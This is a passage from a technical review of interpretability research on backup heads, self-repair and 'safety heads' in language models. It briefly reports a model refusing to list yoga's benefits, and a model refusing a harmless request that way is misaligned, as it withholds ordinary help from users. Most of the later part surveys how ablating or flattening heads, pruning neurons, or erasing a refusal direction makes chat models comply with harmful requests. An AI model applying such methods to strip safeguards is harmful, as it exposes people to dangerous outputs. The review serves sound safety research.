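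Erramilli also removed 239 combinations of heads and tried to predict the results. A model that gave each group of heads a separate effect explained 75% of the variance in combinations left out of the fit. Adding the interaction between name movers and backups raised this to 77%, while adding the interaction between name movers and negative heads raised it to 89%.

The result was different for a measure of refusal in Qwen2.5-7B. A statistical model with no interactions between components explained 98.3% of the variance in interventions left out of the fit, and adding pairwise interactions brought no detectable improvement. This is evidence against strong pairwise backup among the components tested, at the sizes of change tested. It doesn't rule out backups elsewhere in Qwen2.5-7B or ones that respond only to larger changes.

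### Why scores from the intact model can fail

The two-head example might suggest that a cleverer score could find replaceable heads without removing several at once. Gong and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a large class of scores. Their proof constructs a model with a primary set of heads, a backup head and an irrelevant head. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and let b be the backup's output, which is 1 normally and 0 after ablation. The answer is

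answer = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact model, q is 1, so the second term is zero whatever the backup writes. Ablating the backup therefore has no effect, and the derivative with respect to its output is 1 − q = 0. The irrelevant head does not appear in the formula, so its ablation effect and derivative are also zero. The proof gives it the same output as the backup, so any score that uses only a head's own output, derivative and ablation effect must rate the two heads equally.

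Once the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the answer equals b. Ablating the backup now destroys the answer, while ablating the irrelevant head still changes nothing. The primary set can also look useless in the intact model, because the derivative of the answer with respect to q is 1 − b, which is zero as long as the backup works.

The proof covers only backups that are perfectly dormant. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small already contribute a little in the intact model, so ordinary scores don't necessarily fail completely there. The proof also doesn't cover scores that compare heads with one another.

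### Comparing effects before and after a removal

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads that the researcher already knows to be important. It then looks for heads that become more important once that set is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record its scores for all possible next tokens.
2. Ablate each remaining head alone and measure how much the scores change.
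3. Ablate the whole known set and record the scores again, as a new baseline.
4. With the known set still ablated, ablate each remaining head in turn and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the effect in step 2 from the effect in step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

A head's growth is its later effect minus its earlier one, which separates heads that take over from heads that were important all along. A head whose effect rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a growth of 0.5, while a head whose effect stays at 2 has a growth of zero, even though it matters much more.

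Gong and colleagues measure an effect by taking the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every score counts as no change, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The researcher doesn't have to specify a right answer.

The growth also includes interactions among more than two heads. With three name movers in the known set, another head can interact with each of them, with each pair and with all three, for a total of seven interactions. The change in that head's effect is exactly the sum of these interactions, so they don't need to be measured separately. The number of model runs rises in proportion to the number of heads. With 48 sentences, the method took about six seconds on GPT-2 Small and six minutes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

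### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues used the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small as the right answers and the three name movers as the known set. They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Basis of the ranking | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
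| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect without the name movers | 0.758 |
| The same gradient score without the name movers | 0.779 |
| Growth in that gradient score | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |

Gradients work almost as well as ablations if researchers compute the gradients before and after the removal and take the difference. Comparing the two states therefore matters more than the choice of score.

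The result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. When each of the 16 best matches was used as the known set, the average score was about 0.40, which is below chance. Leaving out some name movers did much less harm than including unrelated heads. A single name mover gave a score of 0.94, while all three name movers plus four unrelated heads gave 0.74.

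The area under the curve overstates how well the method finds backups, because only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups. Four of the eight were among the method's top eight heads, and six were in its top 20. The best gradient score from the intact model put none of them in its top eight. Some of the method's other highly ranked heads may also be backups, since the documented list is probably incomplete.

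Gong and colleagues also looked for these heads without ablation. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers from sentence to sentence. This ranking reached 0.93, so the intact model contains enough information to find most of the backups. However, this method also requires knowing the name movers, and the set it identified proved less suitable in later tests.

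Ranking components by growth is designed to find replacements, so it also tends to miss components that contribute to self-repair by opposing the answer less. In Erramilli's measurements, removing the negative heads changed the logit difference by 2.27 with the name movers present and by 0.44 without them. Because their effect shrinks, their growth is negative on this measure, even though their weaker suppression of the answer is an important part of the recovery in GPT-2 Small.

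### Completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues also ran a version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test. They removed the name movers and measured incompleteness as the difference between the full model's loss and the circuit's loss. Adding the method's top eight heads to a circuit without backups lowered incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads resulted in 0.50. The documented circuit, which includes the backups, had an incompleteness of 0.30.

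However, a cruder method, which ranked heads only by their ablation effect after the removal, lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18. Only one of its top eight heads was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the model's loss without containing the heads that compensate for it.

In a stricter test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with each method's top eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for conditional co-ablation, compared with 1.24 for random heads. That gap is large, because removing the documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30, though Gong and colleagues call it a close match. The match was better on the probabilities of all next tokens. Conditional co-ablation clearly finds heads that matter after the removal,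 but the evidence that it isolates the backup branch is weaker.

### Other models and the need for a starting set

No other model has a documented list of backup heads. Gong and colleagues therefore tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. As the known set, they used each model's four strongest induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. They removed these heads along with the method's top ten and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads instead.

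Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as ablating random heads across the eight models. But choosing heads by the best gradient score from the intact model worked about as well, with an average ratio of 6.86 against 6.70 for conditional co-ablation. One Qwen model, where both ratios were above 22, raised both averages considerably. In three of the models, ablating the next-strongest induction heads did more damage than ablating either random heads or the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation.

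This test also gives high scores to heads that were important all along, so it doesn't show that the method found backups. A more direct test measured how much each head had helped the model recover by freezing it after the removal. The method's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 combinations of known sets and prompt formats, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method's large advantage over gradients has so far appeared only for GPT-2 Small's name circuit.

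The main drawback is that the researcher must supply the first set of heads. For refusal, the researcher would need to find heads that already matter in the intact model, and the search could not start if those heads and their backups were exact duplicates. A plausible but wrong starting set could also produce a clear-cut ranking of the wrong heads, as the matched sets did in GPT-2 Small.

### Gradients that overrate redundant parts

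The proof gives a case where a redundant head's gradient is zero. Real gradients can also be too high. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of up to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each model had 20 parts (16 heads and four MLPs). Each part had a gradient score, which measured how sensitive the model's error was to small changes in that part's weights, and a causal score, which was the accuracy lost by ablating it.

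The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversing, with an average correlation of 0.72. For sorting, the average was 0.27, and it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten models that differed only in their random starting point. Ye called parts "Gradient Bloats" if the gradient ranked them at least six places too high, and "Hidden Heroes" if it ranked them at least six places too low. Ablating up to two parts of each kind gave these changes in accuracy, with standard deviations across models:

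| Task | Underrated parts removed | Overrated parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing | −36.4 ± 22.8 points | −10.1 ± 10.4 points |
| Sorting | −13.9 ± 9.4 points | −25.4 ± 23.2 points |

On the reversing task, the gradient ranked critical parts below parts that mattered less. On the sorting task, removing the overrated parts did more damage on average, but the results varied too widely to support a firm conclusion about the order. Ye attributes the inverted ranking to redundancy. The sorting models lost an average of 3.1 points when one overrated part was removed, but 43.8 points when all of them were removed together, with the joint loss ranging from 10 to 73 points between models.

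The joint loss in the sorting models is about four times the sum of the individual losses. These models had about 3.5 overrated heads each, so their individual losses add up to roughly 11 points. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares the loss of a whole group with the average loss of one part.

Some of this excess may have causes other than redundancy. An answer counted as correct only if every number in the list was right, so small errors in several parts could add up to a sudden failure, as in the toy model of refusal with a threshold. Parts also entered the overrated group partly because their individual ablation effects were small, which makes the predicted loss low. Gradients were generally larger in the early layers, regardless of how much the parts there mattered, so position in the network could produce much of the misranking,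 although redundancy is also a plausible explanation.

Ye's result is consistent with the proof because a gradient describes a tiny change, while ablation removes a part entirely. If the other parts can't correct a tiny change exactly but can largely make up for a complete loss, the gradient will be high and the ablation effect low. If the replacement is exact, both are zero.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

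So far, the known circuit has served as a fixed reference, but circuits from automated searches are less stable. Li and Subramani tested whether the same units recur across examples of a task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half the examples.

This circuit covered 88.6% of the units selected for a typical example when the units were heads and whole MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons. However, the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, whereas the difference was close to zero for circuits of heads and MLP layers.

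Size explains part of this contrast. A whole MLP layer contributes to many tasks, so it appears in most circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP layers. The low consistency of neurons is harder to interpret. Different neurons may do the same work on different inputs, or many neurons may have such similar scores that tiny differences determine which ones make the top 10%.

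### Several circuits or several descriptions

One reason a search can return different circuits is that the model contains more than one circuit that can do the job alone. In the two-head example, a search that deletes unnecessary parts one at a time might delete head A and then have to keep B, or delete B and then have to keep A.

Suppose four heads each write 1 unit, and the model gives the right answer if the total exceeds 2.5. The search can delete any one head but must keep the other three. It can therefore return four different circuits, any two of which share two of the four heads. But the model has only one mechanism, the sum of the four contributions, and the circuits are different descriptions of it.

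Deleting a whole circuit from the model distinguishes the two cases. Deleting the circuit that consists of A leaves head B, which still gives the right answer. Deleting any three of the four equal heads leaves a total of 1, and the model fails. Therefore, if two searches for refusal heads returned different sets, the difference alone would not show that the model has a backup.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the next token from an earlier sequence, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were. To find circuits, they used a search that deletes connections between components as long as the output barely changes. They ran the search three times in each model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed set, which gave 75 circuits.

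In the largest model, circuits for two different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the connections that either used, close to the 39% shared by circuits from repeated searches on the same band with fresh tokens. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections common to at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

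The tests might have been unable to detect separate mechanisms, so the researchers tried them on small transformers trained to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two routes shared 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same route shared 79%. Connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms that are as distinct as those in the small models.

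Coarse evaluation can hide the difference between a circuit and the alternatives around it. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each included component, rather than only those the search had selected, the accuracy of the core shared by all five sets rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Defining a circuit as a set of heads includes all of these extra connections, so their contribution counts towards the circuit's measured accuracy.

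The researchers conclude that the search is unstable and that more than one minimal circuit can describe the same computation. They leave open whether the models also contain independent pathways. When they removed a circuit's connections from the full model, accuracy was zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and below half a percent for the other six, which is evidence against a fully separate backup circuit. Alternative routes could still exist if they share some essential connections with the deleted circuit.

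## Safety heads in Llama-2 and in later models

Since 2024, researchers have searched chat models for safety heads, meaning attention heads whose removal makes a model comply with harmful requests. An early result suggested that refusal in a 7-billion-parameter model could depend on a single head. Later studies found different heads, removed far more of them, or found that the parts they had identified mattered no more than random ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers altered the heads.

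### One head in Llama-2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, studied two models from 2023. Llama-2-7B-chat is Meta's chat model and has 1,024 heads. Vicuna-7B is another chat model with the same base model. To avoid generating a full answer for every head and every request, they scored each head by its effect on the next token alone:

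score of a head = KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact model and those of the ablated model

The KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose the intact model opens its reply with a refusal 95% of the time and with one alternative 5% of the time, and ablating a head changes this to 50% each. The score is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49. This score would be the same whether the alternative opened a harmful answer, a harmless one or nonsense. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a large change means the model has moved towards compliance, because the intact model's refusals all start similarly.

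They then tested this assumption on full answers by disturbing the highest-scoring head for each request. Across three sets of harmful requests, Llama-2's average harmful-compliance rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64, and Vicuna's from 0.27 to 0.55.

Zhou and colleagues chose a head separately for each request, so these averages don't show that any particular head matters for refusal in general. They therefore used a second score, which measures how much ablating a head changes the model's last-layer activity over a whole set of harmful requests. Disturbing only the top head by this score raised Llama-2's rate by 0.63 on MaliciousInstruct and by 0.58 on JailbreakBench. When they disturbed each of the 1,024 heads in turn, most had a negligible effect, and the few that mattered were the same on both sets.

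The size of the effect depends on the prompt format, and the rise to 0.64 came from a plain question-and-answer format. In Meta's official chat format with a short system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, and disturbing the safety head raised the share it answered to somewhat above 0.3. Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers should leave out system prompts when they look for safety in a model's weights, because a prompt can produce refusals by itself. Two base models without safety training answered at most about 5% of harmful requests when the prompt contained safety instructions and example answers. The smaller effect is still more relevant to ordinary use, because the official format is closer to how people use the model.

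### Flattening attention and shrinking output

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of disturbing a head. Shrinking multiplies the head's output by a tiny number, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This has nearly the same effect as zero ablation. Flattening makes the head attend equally to every token up to the current one. Suppose a request has 20 tokens and a head puts most of its weight on the one word that makes the request harmful. After flattening, the head gives that word only 5% of its weight at the last token. It still writes to the residual stream, but its output is an equal average of the information from all 20 tokens.

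The table shows how much each intervention raised Llama-2's harmful-compliance rate on MaliciousInstruct.

| Choice of heads | Intervention | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads | Mean over 1–5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same heads for all requests | flattening | +0.63 | +0.72 | +0.66 | +0.68 |
| Same heads for all requests | shrinking | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| New heads for each request | flattening | +0.66 | +0.33 | +0.56 | +0.46 |
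| New heads for each request | shrinking | +0.07 | +0.32 | +0.28 | +0.22 |

When the same heads were used for all requests, flattening one head had a far larger effect than shrinking five nearly to zero. The result was similar on JailbreakBench, with means of 0.63 for flattening and 0.00 for shrinking. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose heads for each request. Shrinking one head still had little effect, but shrinking three raised the rate by 0.32 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.41 on JailbreakBench. Removing several heads together can therefore weaken refusal in Llama-2 if the heads are chosen to suit the request.

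The difference between flattening and shrinking was less consistent in Vicuna. Flattening the same heads for all requests raised its rate by an average of 0.11 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.33 on JailbreakBench, while shrinking them raised it by 0.13 and 0.08.

In Llama-2, the ten heads that scored highest under flattening also had little overlap with the ten that scored highest under shrinking. If each intervention acted on its own highest-scoring heads, the table compares different heads as well as different interventions.

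Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract information about harm from the request, and that flattening prevents them from doing this. They also suggest that a head's influence may persist after its removal because language models have so many redundant parameters. This effect, which resembles self-repair, would make some safety heads look unimportant under shrinking.

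The difference could also arise without any repair, because a flattened head feeds misleading information to later layers, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. In the toy model with eight equal heads and a threshold of 4.5, silencing one head lowers the total from 8 to 7, and the model still refuses. If flattening changes that head's output from +1 to −3, the total falls to 4 and the model complies, even though the head had supplied only an eighth of the refusal signal. The flattening result therefore shows that a wrong output from one head can stop refusals, but not that refusal depends on the head's normal output.

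### What pretraining contributes

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the attention weights of Llama-2-7B-chat with those of its base model and kept the other chat-trained weights. The hybrid refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the original chat model. They conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna share a base model, and the large overlap between their safety heads supports this conclusion.

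The head whose flattening has such a large effect may therefore serve a general function, such as carrying information about the topic of a request. Chat training could then have changed other parts of the model, perhaps the MLP layers, to turn that information into a refusal. But the hybrid result could also be due to redundancy, if chat training changed both the attention weights and the other weights in ways that each suffice for refusal. Undoing the attention changes would then have little effect. Testing the reverse hybrid, with chat-trained attention in the base model, would help distinguish these explanations.

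Ablating the heads barely lowered scores on five standard benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the heads are mainly responsible for safety. Those benchmarks ask the model to choose between given answers. Sok and colleagues' pruned models kept their scores on such tests but became much worse at writing out answers. The benchmark results make severe general damage unlikely, but they are weak evidence that a head affects only safety.

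### Different heads in the same model

A year later, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for safety heads in Llama-2-7B-chat again, and also in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B. They ranked heads by how much each writes along the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream along which refused requests differ from others. For each of 50 harmful requests, they removed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads and used Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognising unsafe text, to judge the answers.

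In Llama-2, some heads ranked near the top for every request. Most of the top 50 were in the middle and upper layers, whereas the earlier search had found safety heads mainly in the early layers. Huang and colleagues note this difference but do not explain it. Both groups studied Llama-2-7B-chat, so the age of the model can't be the reason.

Huang and colleagues' score measures a head's direct effect, which is what the head itself writes along the refusal direction. Zhou and colleagues' score measures the total effect, which includes the resulting changes in all later layers. An early head that detects a dangerous topic might write nothing along the refusal direction but still supply information to the later heads that do, so it would rank high on total effect and low on direct effect. Early and late heads divide the work similarly in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit. Both lists of safety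 heads could therefore be correct for different stages of one computation.

Huang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on a small subset of heads. In their examples, the models that stopped refusing were missing 20 to 50 heads, or roughly 2% to 5% of the total. That is a small share, but far more than one head. The score ignores whether a head makes refusal more or less likely. If some of the removed heads made refusal less likely, removing only the others might have had the same effect with fewer heads.

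The study has no comparison with random heads, so it's unclear how much of the damage is specific to the chosen ones. Huang and colleagues also report that adversarial prompts reduced the top eight heads' combined output along the refusal direction. This fits the idea that those heads matter, but it would also happen if the prompts disrupted an earlier stage that all eight depend on. The researchers propose training models so that refusal depends on more heads.

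Other searches have also found safety heads in different layers. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) extended Zhou and colleagues' score to two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and excluded heads that also ranked high on harmless inputs. The remaining heads were mostly in early layers. Ablating five of them raised harmful compliance by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2 on inputs that the models had previously rejected. The language parts of these models are Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-chat, so the result extends the earlier finding to images but is weak evidence that it holds in other model families. *ASGuard* (2025) repeated the search on newer models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and found safety heads in both early and late layers.

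Two more studies from 2025 support the idea that some heads matter more for refusal than others, though neither tested how removing heads alone changes a model's actual replies. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads in reasoning models that attend to the empty space where the model's reasoning would normally be. The most influential were in the lower layers. Removing them weakened refusal more than removing random heads did, but the study measured this effect with a classifier on the model's internal activity. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that many refusal heads also affect whether a model makes up facts, which is another reason to doubt that safety heads work only on safety. Patching out the shared heads significantly raised harmful compliance, but the experiment also increased the relative contribution of the other heads, which could explain part of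 the rise.

### Larger removals and failed searches

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, trained on/off masks for the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to find the parts critical to safety. This tests whether removing some small set of parts together breaks refusal, so it can find combinations that a ranking of individual heads would miss. The table shows harmful compliance and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

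| Parts removed | Harmful compliance | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 69.7% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 64.2% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 64.2% |

When the method could remove only whole attention heads, it removed about 91 of the model's 1,024, and the model still didn't comply with about 40% of the harmful requests. Removing a tiny share of neurons weakened refusal more and damaged general knowledge less. Refusal in this model therefore seems easier to isolate in neurons than in whole heads. Yu and colleagues also count single output channels in attention layers as neurons, so this result doesn't show that refusal is located in the MLP layers.

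They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the safety circuit and removing everything else. With 0.32% of the heads (about three) and 1.38% of the neurons, the model complied with none of the harmful requests. They conclude that the circuit is sufficient for refusal. But a model with about three heads might be unable to write a harmful answer, or any coherent answer, which would also produce a compliance rate of zero. Testing whether it answers harmless requests would help distinguish this from refusal.

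Two 2026 papers on attacks, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* and *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that removing any single head, or up to 20 together, left refusal almost unchanged in the models they tested.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched among larger components of LLaVA-1.6-13B and also found none that were indispensable. The 81 components were the model's attention layers, its MLP layers and the projector that passes image information to the language model. They ranked the components by swapping in activations from matched harmless inputs and measuring the change in the scores of refusal words. They then pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components and compared the result with that of pruning ten random sets of 30.

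Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the replies to 420 harmful inputs into genuine refusals, incoherent failures and harmful compliance.

| Components pruned by half | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 "safety-critical" components | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 random components (mean) | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
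| The other 51 components | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |

Pruning the supposedly critical components reduced refusal no more than pruning random ones. The projector ranked highest, yet pruning it alone reduced refusal by only 3.2 points. Swapping a component's activations can therefore have a strong effect even when the model doesn't depend much on that component.

The experiment provides limited evidence about safety heads. Its components are whole layers with dozens of heads each, and all of them kept half their weights. If the random sets were drawn from all 81 components, each would have shared about 11 with the critical set by chance, making a real difference harder to detect. The intact model also complied with 61% of the harmful inputs, so its refusal rate had less room to fall than Llama-2's. Elluru and colleagues conclude that safety is neither fully localised nor fully diffuse. Their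 data show that this ranking failed to find indispensable layers, but don't rule out an indispensable head within a layer.

### Why the results conflict

The kind of intervention explains more of the conflict than any other factor, because it produces the same split within a single model. Silencing up to five fixed heads in Llama-2 had almost no effect, much like the later failures, while flattening one head had a large effect. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives related evidence from the newer Llama-3-8B. It corrupted the signal of selected heads instead of removing it, and the model moved from refusal to compliance as more heads were corrupted. The paper calls this ablation, although the heads still write to the residual stream, so its result could easily be misread as contradicting studies that set heads to zero.

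*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, treats even a large effect from ordinary zero ablation only as evidence that a model needs the heads "under complete removal". Mean ablation of the same heads could have a smaller effect.

Differences between model generations may contribute, but the evidence for them is weaker. The clearest cases of refusal depending on five or fewer heads come from Llama-2 and models built from it. In Llama-3.1, even removing 91 heads left many refusals in place, but these studies also used different interventions. To isolate the effect of generation, researchers would have to flatten and silence the same heads in old and new models, with the same requests, prompt format and judge.

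Models of similar age also differ. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that refuse either because a request is harmful or because they don't know the answer. Ablating heads tied to not knowing the answer usually reduced the internal signal for that kind of refusal more than ablating random heads did. In Gemma, the same ablation strengthened the signal on harmful requests, and refusal seemed to involve more of the model. Ablating heads common to both kinds of refusal had smaller and less consistent effects. These measurements concern internal signals, so they don't show how often the models would have refused.

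Counting incoherent output as safe can hide damage to refusal. Zhou and colleagues counted very short or repetitive answers as safe. They report that Llama-2's compliance rate peaked at about three flattened heads and then fell because the model started to produce nonsense. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen-7B, which increasingly replied that it was not sure what the user meant. These replies made up 0% of responses with 50 heads removed, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. Llama Guard does not classify such replies as harmful, so the harmfulness rate can fall while the model gets worse at understanding requests.

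Elluru and colleagues avoided this problem by counting incoherent replies separately from refusals. When they pruned half the weights in the whole model, refusals fell from 39.0% to 22.0%, and another 22.0% of replies were incoherent. Compliance also fell, from 61.0% to 56.1%, which alone would look like a gain in safety.

The count of harmful answers can also be too high. Zhou and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a coherent but harmless answer without any of those phrases counted as harmful. A model that had lost track of the request could therefore seem to comply. Their list also included common words such as "However", which can appear in a harmful answer and make it count as safe. They read outputs by hand to improve the rules, but the exact rise from 0.04 to 0.64 still depends on those rules. Counting errors are unlikely to explain the whole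 gap between flattening and shrinking, since the same rules applied to both.

Self-repair could explain why removing a few heads does so little, but none of these results establishes it. Zhou, Huang, Yu, Elluru and their colleagues measured the damaged models' replies, not whether later components had changed their contributions to refusal. As in the toy model, heads that each supply a small share of the refusal signal would give the same results. That would also explain why shrinking three heads in Llama-2 did much more than shrinking one when the researchers chose the heads separately for each request. Erramilli's measurements in Qwen2.5-7B favour this simpler explanation, at least for the components tested, because their combined effect on refusal was close to the sum of their separate effects.

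To find self-repair, researchers would have to remove a safety head, see which later components change their direct effect on refusal, and then freeze those components, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Heads that push against refusal

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They found heads whose removal strengthens refusal, although searches for safety heads usually assume that removal can only weaken it. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's last-layer activity whether it would refuse, and tracked the classifier's score from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

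In models with poor safety, the refusal score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, where it dropped sharply. These tokens are a fixed marker that closes the reasoning. Models with better safety showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

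They then ran the classifier on each head's output separately at the point of the drop. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score, and the researchers called these refusal suppression heads. Two of the poorly aligned models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model, originally complied with 31% to 32% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Ablating heads at a 3% threshold reduced this to below 10%.

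The classifier may not measure refusal alone. It was trained on harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had answered, so it could have learned to detect harmful topics. A high score during the reasoning might then mean only that the model had detected the harm. The ablation result is stronger evidence that the heads affect behaviour, because a separate model judged the replies themselves. However, Yin and colleagues do not report testing whether the ablated models also refused more harmless requests.

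They say one limit of ablation as a remedy is self-repair, which here would work against safety because later components could restore part of the suppression. They also warn that ablating many heads can make the output collapse, and that removing a head may harm other abilities that depend on it. They recommend fine-tuning on selected examples instead.

Suppression heads also complicate the search for heads that support refusal. The suppression heads may respond to the refusal signal, as GPT-2 Small's negative heads respond to the name movers, but Yin and colleagues did not test this. If they do, removing a head that supports refusal would also weaken the suppression, so that head would look less important than it is. If the suppression heads respond only to the marker that closes the reasoning, they would suppress refusal as strongly after the removal as before.

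## The refusal direction as a signal that many heads share

Researchers looking for safety heads try to find which parts of a model produce refusal. Others study what those parts write to the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that refusal seemed to depend on. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

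If refusal depends on one direction, the number of heads that support it matters less than whether they all write along that direction.

### Many writers, one channel

A direction can be represented by an arrow r of length 1 in the space of residual stream vectors. The strength of the refusal signal in a stream vector x is its component along that arrow, r · x. In the toy model with eight equal heads, each head's output h has a component of 1, so

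r · x = r · h₁ + r · h₂ + … + r · h₈ = 8

Anything the heads write at right angles to the refusal direction r doesn't affect r · x. Deleting the direction sets r · x to 0, however many heads write along it, and leaves the rest of the vector x unchanged. Backup heads that start writing when the others stop can't restore the signal, because they write along the same deleted direction.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar arrangement in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The largest contribution from a single head was 11.7% of what all the heads together wrote to the refusal signal. The top ten heads contributed 45%, and the top 67 contributed 80%. MLP layers supplied 38% of the whole signal. Yet blocking a single direction cut the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero. The head percentages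 describe contributions in the intact model, so they don't show how many heads the model could lose and still refuse.

The signal may be narrow because of how developers train refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests that training on similar refusals changes the model in only a few directions, and reports that more varied opening words can spread the signal across more directions.

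### Where the single-direction account falls short

Arditi and colleagues' own results contain an exception. They measured how often each model complied with 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with and without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

| Model | Intact, with system prompt | Direction erased, with system prompt | Direction erased, no system prompt |
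|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with it the models still avoided most harmful answers after the refusal direction was removed, so they must have had some other way to act on those instructions. Qwen's system prompt is minimal and had little effect, although further tests suggested that the wording alone doesn't explain the difference between the two model families. A system prompt offers this protection only when the developer controls it, since someone running the model privately can leave it out.

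The evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal is also weaker than the evidence that it is necessary. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that adding a moderate amount of the direction to Qwen2.5-7B cut the share of requests the model answered from 100% to 0%, but that explicit refusals reached 84% only at four times that strength. Adding the direction can therefore stop a model from answering without making it refuse coherently.

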